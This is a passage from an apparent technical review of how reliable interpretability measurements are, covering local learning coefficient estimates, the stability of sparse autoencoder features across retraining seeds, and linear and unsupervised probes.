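Deep linear networks can be used to check directly whether an estimate is right. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, so it computes the same functions as a single matrix but has a much more complicated loss. The smallest example has two parameters and computes $w_2w_1x$. If the correct product is 6, then (2, 3) and (1, 6) are both perfect solutions, as is every other point on the curve $w_2w_1 = 6$. Only movement across the curve changes the loss, so the LLC is 1/2, compared with 1 for two fully constrained parameters.

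Mathematicians have worked out the LLC for much larger networks of this kind. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the results to test five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. In these large networks they use only the most degenerate solutions, those with the lowest LLC, because calculating the LLC of other solutions becomes too slow beyond about 10,000 parameters. They start each run at a perfect solution, run it for 50,000 steps and discard the first 90% of the steps.

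They score the samplers in two ways. Relative error is the gap between the true and estimated LLC, divided by the true LLC. The order preservation rate is the share of pairs of networks that the estimates put in the right order. A sampler can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose three networks have true LLCs of 100, 120 and 150. Estimates of 50, 60 and 75 are all half the true value, yet every pair is in the right order. Estimates of 112, 108 and 150 are never off by more than 12%, but they reverse the first two networks. Studies that follow the LLC over training depend mainly on getting the order right.

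Two adaptive samplers, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, did best on both measures for the larger networks. RMSPropSGLD rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, and AdamSGLD is based on the Adam optimiser. All five samplers reached an average error near zero at some step size, but the adaptive ones did so over a wider range of step sizes. They also began to order the networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values, which supports the common practice of trusting LLC comparisons more than LLC values.

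Within the 10-million-parameter class, the networks ranged from 2 to 20 layers and from 500 to 2,000 units wide, so many pairs must have had very different LLCs and been easy to order. Successive checkpoints of one network may differ far less and so be harder to order. The errors also depended on the type of solution. In the small networks, plain SGLD was accurate at ordinary solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers overestimated it at ordinary solutions, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. If training moves a network from one type of solution to the other, part of the change in its estimated LLC will come from a change in the sampler's bias.

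Deep linear networks are also a simple case, because their LLC is always half the number of independent constraints on the parameters. A general network can have directions that contribute 1/4 or some other fraction. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also tried the samplers on single attention heads in a four-layer transformer. They had no true value to compare the estimates with, so they judged the curves by their consistency. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, and it failed outright when its step size was too large. Plain SGLD was inconsistent and could return a plausible but inaccurate number without an obvious sign of error.

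### The baseline and the noise

The estimator subtracts the loss at $w^*$, so an error in that baseline shifts the estimate from every chain by the same amount. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Cai trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and ran five sampling trials at every checkpoint. The table gives the average over the five networks.

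| Statistic | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, baseline from the checkpoint itself | −3,161.1 | 252.7 | 373.4 |
| Mean loss, baseline from the lowest point on the chain | 235.0 | 116.8 | 90.9 |
| Mean loss, baseline from the final checkpoint | 4,322.5 | 502.8 | 90.9 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,083.6 | 800.9 | 558.8 |
| Variance, corrected for noise | 1,385.0 | 179.8 | 228.1 |

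The estimate rises between epochs 40 and 100 with the conventional baseline (first row), but falls in all five networks with either of the other two baselines. A researcher could report growing or shrinking complexity from the same chains, depending on the baseline, and running more chains would not show which is right.

The last two rows use the variance of the loss along the chain. Imai proved in 2019 that, under the usual assumptions of the theory, $(n\beta)^2$ times this variance also approaches the LLC. This method needs no baseline, because subtracting a constant from every loss leaves the variance unchanged. But the recorded losses are computed on random batches, so their variance includes batch noise as well as the real change in loss as the chain moves, and the factor $(n\beta)^2$ magnifies both.

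Cai separates batch noise from real variation in the loss by measuring the loss on several fresh batches without moving the parameters. If $N$ batches at one point give losses with variance $s^2$, the noise in their mean has a variance of about $s^2/N$. Averaging this over the chain and subtracting it from the variance of the means gives an unbiased estimate of the real variation along that chain. The correction works whether or not the chain has converged, but it does nothing about a chain that has explored the wrong region.

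In a toy problem, Cai sampled the loss $u^2$ with $n\beta$ set to 10,000, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, and averaged 64 measurements at each point. Without noise, the estimate should be about 0.55. The noise should add $10^8\times0.002^2/64$, or 6.25. Over five trials, the uncorrected estimate was 6.83 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the corrected one was 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The uncorrected estimate was wrong but more repeatable, since its standard deviation relative to its size was less than a tenth of the corrected estimate's.

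In the digit networks, noise accounted for 55.1% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59.2% at epoch 100. At epoch 40, the share was between 77.0% and 78.1% in each of the five networks. The uncorrected variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in all five, but the corrected variance reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28.5% to 39.4%. Using only the uncorrected figures would have given Cai the wrong direction for the underlying variation in every network.

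Cai then repeated the measurement at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with four localisation radii. An early drop followed by a late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius. The size of the rise was much less stable, averaging 5.5 at the smallest radius and 101.1 at twice the standard radius. At the largest radius, even the uncorrected variance rose. The pattern disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the variation, so the late rise may partly reflect the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic that depends on the chosen radius, not as the LLC itself. These results all come from one small architecture on one easy dataset.

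### A billion-parameter test

Ji and colleagues ask how far SGLD moves a language model, Pythia-1B, when the task is to predict the closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. Earlier work on models of this scale had left the question open. They first define a region in which the model still behaves much as it did before sampling. Within this region, accuracy may change by at most two percentage points and no block of weights may move by more than half its typical size. There are also limits on the loss and the predicted probabilities.

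The experiment ran SGLD on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints, with two chains each. Under the standard settings of a widely used software library, none of the 48 chains ended inside the region. The median displacement was about three times the typical size of a weight at the smaller step size and nearly seven times at the larger. Changing the temperature did not affect the displacement, because the noise determined it.

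In every setting, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative. At the smaller step size, the median was −172, which corresponds to a fall in loss of about 0.27 when divided by an $n\beta$ of 636. Ji and colleagues explain that the gradient term, though weak next to the noise, was in effect training the model on the small set of bracket strings. The chains had moved to weights that predicted those strings better and were no longer close to the original model.

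The weaker gradient in their large set of SGLD runs led to a different failure. At the final checkpoint, sampling raised the full model's loss from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so sampling had removed nearly all of the model's predictive ability. If sampling damages the model to a similar degree at every checkpoint, the average sampled loss is nearly constant, and the LLC estimate is roughly a constant minus the trained model's loss. Across all 154 checkpoints, the full-model estimate had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the ordinary loss, so it mostly repeated the training curve with its sign reversed. The estimates for single components carried more information, since they still followed the development of a bracket-related feature after the loss was controlled for.

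Stronger localisation did not make the method work. To hold the weights within a twentieth of their typical size, $\gamma$ had to be about 700,000, compared with 100 in the standard settings. At that strength, the gradient of the loss was negligible and the chain sampled the localising Gaussian. Ji and colleagues conclude that researchers must impose the region on the draws directly, because no tuning of the chain will produce it. They tested only plain SGLD on one model, with chains of 160 steps, so RMSPropSGLD or much longer chains might behave differently.

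Their own estimates use small, controlled displacements, and the rankings were very stable. When they halved and doubled the radius and the inverse temperature for 18 components, the rank correlation with the original results was never below 0.975, although doubling the radius roughly quadrupled the estimates. At low temperatures, where the loss counts for more, the dependence on localisation was weaker but persisted. A plot of the estimate against $1/\gamma$ on logarithmic axes was close to a straight line with a slope of 0.6, so making the localisation ten times weaker multiplied the estimate by about four. They found no plateau, which a true LLC would produce.

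The rankings of the 144 components were less stable when Ji and colleagues changed how they measured displacement. Measuring it relative to the typical weight in each block and measuring it in absolute units gave rankings with a correlation of 0.72 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. The choice ought not to matter, because Lau and colleagues proved that smooth changes of coordinates leave the LLC unchanged. The absolute scale of the perturbation also changed, so coordinates may not explain the whole difference. Still, a claim that one head has a higher LLC than another depends at these scales on how one measures distance between weights.

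The rankings are also somewhat related to what the components do. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of switching each component off on bracket strings, but only 0.16 on natural text. Total curvature provides most of this information without sampling chains, because it ranked the components almost exactly as the estimates did, with a correlation of 0.997.

Shared seeds complicate the error bars on comparisons. Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC for eight attention heads together and for each head alone, to test whether the separate estimates sum to the joint one. The joint estimate was 3.899 and the sum was 4.137, a gap of 0.238. All the runs reused the same seeds, so their errors may be correlated, and the usual rule of adding squared standard errors can't be relied on. They instead added the standard errors without squaring them, which gives an upper limit whatever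 the correlation. This limit was 0.042, with 0.026 from the eight separate runs and 0.016 from the joint run, and the gap is 5.7 times as large. If the eight errors had been equal and independent, their sum would have had a standard error of only about 0.009. The choice of rule does not affect the conclusion at the final checkpoint, but it could affect whether a reader sees an effect at two earlier checkpoints, where the gap was less than twice the upper limit.

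### Susceptibilities

The same sampler can also estimate related measurements called susceptibilities. A susceptibility describes how a quantity $\phi$, such as the loss when only one attention head varies, would respond if the training data shifted slightly towards another kind of text. If the shift adds a small multiple of $\Delta L$ to the loss, the average of $\phi$ changes at a rate of $-n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L)$, where the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. Ji and colleagues note that researchers have applied LLC estimates and related susceptibility methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. A covariance needs no baseline, which removes that source of error but not the others. If both losses come from the same random batch, their noise can be correlated and produce a spurious covariance. If the chains have left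 the neighbourhood of the trained model, they describe the responses of a different network, even when they agree with one another.

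## How many features return when a sparse autoencoder is retrained

An SAE is a dictionary of thousands of directions in no particular order, so feature 100 in one SAE has no special connection with feature 100 in another. Researchers therefore have to decide which features to compare before measuring agreement. This step isn't necessary for LLC estimates, which are single numbers.

### Matching features between runs

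Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in the first SAE with the most similar feature in the second, measured by cosine similarity, so two features can have the same counterpart. One-to-one matching gives every feature a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The usual method, the Hungarian algorithm, takes time that grows with the cube of the dictionary size. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported in a blog post that one comparison of two SAEs with 131,000 features took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory.

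Suppose two features in the first SAE both have a cosine of 0.8 with the same feature in the second, and all other cosines are much lower. Nearest-neighbour matching counts both features as found, while one-to-one matching counts only one. Such cases seem to be rare. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 98% of the features matched by either method were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose also found that the choice of method barely changed their results.

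The choice of which weights to compare matters more. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is its entry in the dictionary, and an encoder direction, which determines the inputs it responds to. Most studies compare only the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test, counting a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both match it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for each.

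### Three measures of agreement

The shared fraction is the percentage of features whose match in the other SAE has a cosine above a cutoff, usually 0.7.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a measure without a cutoff, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It is the average cosine after the best one-to-one matching. For dictionaries with $F$ features $a_i$ and $b_j$,

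$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\big|\cos(a_i,b_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one assignments. The absolute value means that two features pointing in opposite directions count as a perfect match. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average over all pairs.

Gerasimov and colleagues calculate a reappearance rate for each feature, the share of retrained SAEs that contain a match for it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

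These measures can give conflicting results even with three features. The table shows four imaginary training recipes. For each one, a researcher trains an SAE, retrains it three times, and compares the original with every rerun.

| Recipe | Cosines of the three features with their matches | Shared fraction | PW-MCC | Reappearance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 in every rerun | 67% | 0.70 | 100%, 100%, 0% |
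| B | The same values, but a different feature gets the 0.20 each time | 67% | 0.70 | 67%, 67%, 67% |
| C | 0.72 for all three in every rerun | 100% | 0.72 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| D | 0.68 for all three in every rerun | 0% | 0.68 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Recipes A and B have the same shared fraction and PW-MCC, but two of recipe A's features return every time and none of recipe B's do. Recipes C and D have almost identical PW-MCCs but opposite results on the other two measures, because their cosines fall just on either side of the cutoff. Any of the four recipes could produce a PW-MCC of about 0.7.

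### What the retraining studies found

In the lowest well-known result, Paulo and Belrose found that two seeds of their largest SAE shared only 30% of their features. This SAE had 131,000 features and was trained on activations from a feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Two seeds of their smaller SAE, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42%. They then trained seven more seeds of the smaller SAE and found that about 35% of the features in a typical seed had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This percentage fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

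Even these figures are not very precise. EleutherAI's earlier blog post gave 53%, not 42%, for two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same layer for the same number of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads). A difference of ten points between two studies with different designs should therefore be interpreted cautiously.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained seven types of SAE on Pythia 160M, with 16,384 features and three seeds per setting. The best type reached a PW-MCC of 0.82, and the same type reached 0.79 on the larger Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features. Common features had higher cosine similarity across seeds than rare ones. The mean cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common. However, those two groups contained only 127 and 33 features. The three groups in between held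 99% of the features and had means of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.89. Cosines also varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.21 in the largest, so frequency is only a rough guide to whether a particular feature will return.

Gerasimov and colleagues did by far the most reruns, training 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, and changing only the starting weights. The average reappearance rate was about 75%. Roughly 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable, while the remaining 38% returned in some runs but not others. They also varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens. More training helps, but on this evidence it will not eliminate the unstable features.

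A smaller percentage of features return when the dictionary is larger. Paulo and Belrose found this when they increased the number of features and kept the other settings the same. In EleutherAI's blog post, matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave different partners for over 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features, so these features failed to match even without a similarity cutoff. The larger SAE may still contain the features that a smaller one found, even if the percentage is lower.

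Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, an SAE should first learn the ones most common in its training data, and a larger SAE should keep those and add rarer ones. They tested this on SAEs trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages. As the theory predicts, 73% of the directions in a 4,096-feature SAE for a Gemini embedding model had a match in each of five larger SAEs. The rarer features that larger SAEs add may be the ones that vary from seed to seed. That would fit the frequency pattern that Song and colleagues found, although text embeddings may behave differently from the activations inside a language model.

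The number of features active at once can matter more than dictionary size. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds per setting. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. The stable share was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. With 256, most features had almost stopped firing, but even among those still in use, only about 16% were stable.

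### TopK against ReLU

Most of the SAEs in these figures are TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each input and set the rest to zero. The older ReLU type sets only negative entries to zero and relies on a penalty in the training loss to keep most of the others small or inactive. Researchers disagree about which type is more stable.

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones, even when the two had similar numbers of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern, and the difference was large. In the table, explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

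| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Song and colleagues instead found that TopK autoencoders were more consistent across training runs than ReLU ones. On Pythia 160M, the PW-MCC was 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.79 for TopK and 0.57 for ReLU.

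Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, read the papers by Song and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues, along with the code from Song's group. They found that both groups changed only the starting weights, as Paulo and Belrose did, and so ruled out different sources of randomness as the reason these studies' results differ.

The difference in metrics does not explain much either. In Gerasimov and colleagues' first ReLU setting, 81% of the features had a match in at least 95% of the reruns, so at least 77% of all comparisons between a feature and a rerun gave a cosine of 0.7 or more. Even if every other cosine were zero, the average would be 0.77 × 0.7, or 0.54, which is above Song and colleagues' value of 0.47. Unless one-to-one matching matters far more for ReLU SAEs than it did for TopK ones, the two groups' ReLU SAEs did differ in stability. Gerasimov and colleagues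 also tried a range of cutoffs, and ReLU was more stable than TopK at all of them.

Dead features are a better explanation. These features never or almost never fire, so training barely moves them from their random starting directions. There is no reason to expect them to match between seeds, but PW-MCC includes them in its average. Song and colleagues report more dead features in their ReLU SAEs than in their TopK ones, and many matched pairs with a cosine near zero. If the live ReLU features were as consistent as the TopK dictionary as a whole, at least 42% of the ReLU dictionary would have to be dead to lower the average from 0.82 to 0.47. That share is high but possible for an SAE trained without a method for reviving dead features. Gerasimov and colleagues used such a method, and under 1% of the features in their ReLU SAEs were unstable, so hardly any can have been stuck at random directions.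 Brzozowski and Chung note that Paulo and Belrose suggested dead features as a partial explanation when other researchers raised the conflict.

Tuning probably accounts for some of the rest. Song and colleagues chose the setting with the highest PW-MCC for each type of autoencoder. On Pythia, this was $k=20$ for TopK, the lowest value they tried, and low values of $k$ tend to give more stable features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' results, lowering $k$ from 64 to 32 closes about a third of the gap with the first ReLU setting. The best ReLU penalty on Pythia was the highest in the range, so a stronger one might have scored better. On Gemma, however, the best settings for both types lay inside the range, and TopK still scored higher.

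The ReLU advantage is less impressive once reconstruction quality is considered, although reconstruction quality does not explain why the studies disagree. With about 60 active features, the ReLU SAE is 29 percentage points more stable than the TopK SAE but explains less of the variance (0.833 against 0.892). Between ReLU and TopK settings with nearly equal explained variance (0.856 and 0.862), the gap shrinks to about 15 points, and the ReLU SAE needs almost three times as many active features. Part of the ReLU SAE's stability may come from leaving out the variation that is hardest to represent consistently.

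The base models also differ. Both results in favour of ReLU come from GPT-2, whereas Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. The choice of model can make a large difference. In their study, JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each feature, had a PW-MCC of 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma. Dead features are probably the largest single cause of the conflict on Pythia, and tuning is probably a smaller one, but the evidence does not settle which type is more stable in general. A proper test would train both types on the same models, with equal numbers of active features, and report live features separately.

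### How much depends on the 0.7 cutoff

EleutherAI's blog post gives a practical reason for the 0.7 cutoff. When a feature's encoder and decoder directions matched it to different partners, which suggests a poor match, at least one of the two cosines was below 0.7 in over 99% of cases. Later studies mostly cite one another for the cutoff. Peng and colleagues follow Paulo and Belrose, and Lim and colleagues follow Gerasimov and colleagues.

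A higher cutoff lowers the stable share and raises the unstable share for every type of SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. The types stayed in the same order, so a claim that one type is more stable than another depends less on the cutoff than a claim that "52% of features are stable". The agreement between seeds that a paper reports also depends on which measure it uses. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied three measures to the same SAEs. About 50% of live features had a match above 0.7 by decoder direction, but only 35% met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, and the mean of the highest cosines was about 0.7.

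Lim and colleagues tested whether matches above 0.7 could arise by chance from the geometry of the dictionaries. They randomly rotated one of the two dictionaries, which keeps its internal structure but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no feature had a match above 0.7. In the original dictionaries, the activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90 with 64 or 128 active features, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. So in these SAEs, features matched above 0.7 were usually the same in the sense that they responded to the same tokens.

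Requiring matched features to have the same effect on the model is a harder test. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied it to two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the feature's match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

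All the passing pairs had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, so the cutoff did exclude matches with different effects, but it also let many through. Of the pairs above the cutoff, 59%, 79% and 89% passed in the three settings, so in the worst setting 41% of the pairs counted as "shared" could not replace each other.

The reason is partly simple geometry. Li gives a formula for the same error at the layer where the removal happens, before the rest of the model has processed the change:

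$$\text{error}=1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how well the two features' activations agree across the inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the features fire in perfect proportion, $\rho=1$ and the best possible strength ratio is $r=c$, which gives an error of $1-c^2$. With a cosine of 0.7 the error is 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25. To get below the limit, the cosine must be at least 0.87. Later layers can change the result, but ranking pairs by their error at the edited layer gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their error at the output, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. Li also fitted a rule in advance to predict from the cosines alone which pairs would pass. It required cosines of 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder, and it was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs.

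A cutoff of 0.7 is therefore reasonable for claiming that another run found a similar feature, but too low for claiming that removing or amplifying the feature would have the same effect whichever run it came from.

### What stable and unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how removing stable or unstable features affects an SAE. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four times as many unstable features to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it substantially. The pattern was the same when they fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

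Li found something similar in the image models. In two of the settings, the features whose effect carried over to all four other seeds reconstructed more of the variance than any of 200 random feature sets of the same size. This held in nine SAEs out of ten. Ranking features by cosine similarity selected almost the same ones.

Unstable features may still matter, because both tests measure averages over all inputs, which give little weight to rare events. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.0001. Song and colleagues warn that consistency measures may favour common patterns over rare but important ones, such as features for low-resource languages. Frequency is also only loosely related to stability. Paulo and Belrose found many features that appeared under only one seed yet fired more often than features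 that all nine SAEs shared.

Some unstable directions also seem useful for reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues further trained a dictionary made of stable features, some features drifted towards directions with lower reappearance rates.

### Remedies and their costs

Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M with weight regularisation, adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the training loss. The share of live features that met Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

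The penalty also caused about 90% of the features to die. In the SAEs with 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained active. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 shared features, and 2% of 16,384 is about 330. The penalty may therefore have less than doubled the number of reproducible features while removing most of the others. Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but did not test, that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would have learned much the same dictionary. That would fit the finding that small dictionaries are more stable.

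They also tried steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards the feature's topic. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. This counts only features for which a language model could produce a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 features from the regularised SAE had none. If we count those as failures, the 13.0% falls to 8.0%.

The starting point of under 2% is surprisingly low. Lim and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on the third layer of Pythia-70M, and without any weight penalty 64% of their features had matches in both other runs. Their matching rule was more lenient because it compared only decoder directions, but fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's unregularised features had a match even by that standard. The twofold difference in dictionary size hardly seems enough to explain the gap. Training length could matter more,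 since stability in Lim and colleagues' SAEs rose steeply between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. A remedy that improves a low baseline tenfold can still leave an SAE less stable than an ordinary one in another study.

Archetypal SAEs restrict the dictionary instead. A clustering algorithm first finds several thousand typical activation vectors, and every feature must then be a weighted average of these vectors or close to such an average. Fel and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and reported much more stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung found that the stability came from starting every run with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, which made the dictionaries identical before training.

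To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung trained ordinary TopK SAEs from the same cluster centres. Distance in the table is one minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower is more stable. R² measures reconstruction quality, where 1 is best.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia 160M | R², Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
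| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed better. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, they converged more slowly than ordinary SAEs. After 50 million tokens of training, the distance between runs was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs, compared with 0.17 for ordinary ones. The tests used the original settings and covered only one language model layer and images of rabbits, so the archetypal restriction may help in other cases, but the original comparison could not have shown that it did.

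Brzozowski and Chung found a second problem in how the published code measures similarity. Activations often share a large mean, which also shifts the cluster centres and makes their directions from the origin more alike. In Pythia, the average cosine between different centres was 0.36, and subtracting the mean reduced it to 0.002. Without this correction, two dictionaries can look similar because of a shared mean that is unrelated to their features.

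SAEs in published collections can also share a starting seed without users noticing. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. They suspect that this contributed to the good matches another group had reported between the features of neighbouring layers. Fixing the starting weights makes results easier to reproduce exactly, but the resulting agreement cannot show that independent runs would find the same features.

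Pooling uses the disagreement between runs to choose better features. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared across runs. They built a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on a standard set of interpretability tests, whereas an SAE built from the least stable features did much worse. Pooling a modest number of SAEs was enough for stable features to make up most of the new dictionary. The main drawback is the compute needed for the extra training runs. Selecting for high reappearance rates also probably discards rare features, which tend to return least often.

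Lim and colleagues reduce the compute needed to decide which features to trust by predicting stability from a single run. Their classifier uses six statistics, such as how often a feature fires and how similar it is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. To their surprise, features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to return than isolated ones. The test left out the ambiguous features that returned in only one of the two other runs, so performance on a whole dictionary would be lower.

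The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as on the one it was trained on. On GPT-2 it scored 77% with the statistics rescaled for that model, but only 41%, worse than guessing, without rescaling. It also scored only 70% when Lim and colleagues trained it on SAEs from early in training and applied it to later ones. Anyone using it on a new kind of model would still have to retrain a few SAEs to check its predictions.

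## What varies when a probe is retrained

Retraining a probe is quick, and the result is usually a single score, so there are no features to match between runs, but knowing what a rerun has tested is harder. A new seed may change the probe's starting weights, the split between training and test examples, or both, but not the layer the researcher chose to read. The test set is also a finite sample, so the score is uncertain even when every rerun gives the same one.

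### Starting weights and the split

The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which turns an activation vector $h$ into a probability through a weighted sum $w^\top h+b$. With a penalty on large weights, training minimises

$$\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top h_i+b)}\big)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This function has a single lowest point, so a sound optimiser reaches the same weights wherever it starts. *The Confidence Manifold* uses a penalised probe, so its seeds can change the probe only by changing the training examples.

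The probes in *Encoded but Not Decoded* have no weight penalty. Each trains on 47 examples and has far more features than examples, so many different directions separate the examples perfectly. The loss has no minimum, because scaling up the weights of a perfect separator always lowers it further. The final weights therefore depend on the starting weights. Under plain gradient descent, every update is a weighted sum of the training activations, so any part of the starting weights perpendicular to all those activations stays unchanged. That part has no effect on the training examples but adds noise to the score of a new one. A penalty would shrink it to zero. The paper's optimiser, Adam, rescales each update, which makes the effect of the starting weights more complicated but does not remove it.

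Probes with hidden layers can reach different solutions even with a penalty, because their loss has many local minima, like that of an SAE. Unsupervised probes have a further problem, which is that the training objective may not single out the property of interest. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known example, contrast-consistent search, in 2022 as a way to find truth without labels. The probe gives probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ to a statement and its negation, and training minimises

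$$(p^++p^--1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss rewards probabilities that add up to 1, and the second penalises answering 0.5 to both statements. A probe can satisfy both terms by tracking any property that reliably differs between the two statements, so different starting weights can lead to different properties. Burns and colleagues trained from ten random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss. This choice uses no labels, but a low loss does not show that the probe tracks truth.

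Later results were mixed. *The Confidence Manifold* tested contrast-consistent search on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The method's AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 across four models, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for probes trained on labels. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2024 that truth probes did not generalise to texts containing negations, as Stacey, Orgad and colleagues recount in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026).

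### Same accuracy, different direction

Suppose that two coordinates of the activations are both 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both classify every statement correctly, but the cosine between their weights is 0. Reruns could produce either probe, and accuracy would be 100% every time. Someone who only reads the probe's output could ignore the difference as long as the two coordinates also agree on new data, but it would matter to a researcher who used the direction for steering.

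Published checks often cover a probe's accuracy but not its direction. *The Confidence Manifold* uses three seeds for its classification results and a single seed for its steering experiments. It compares probe directions across layers and datasets, but not across seeds. On Qwen2-7B, steering along the probe's direction moved the error rate from 0.61 at one extreme to 0.52 at the other, while a random direction moved it by less than one percentage point. The test used 617 questions, so the effect of this direction is fairly well measured. But the direction came from one set of 200 training questions, and another 200 might have given a different direction with a different effect.

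High accuracy also does not guarantee that steering will work. *Encoded but Not Decoded* steered Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the direction of a probe with an accuracy of 0.83, and none of the tested answers changed at any strength. An unstable direction cannot fully explain this failure, because steering along the difference between the two class means also failed, and that difference does not depend on starting weights.

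### Three seeds and 48 items

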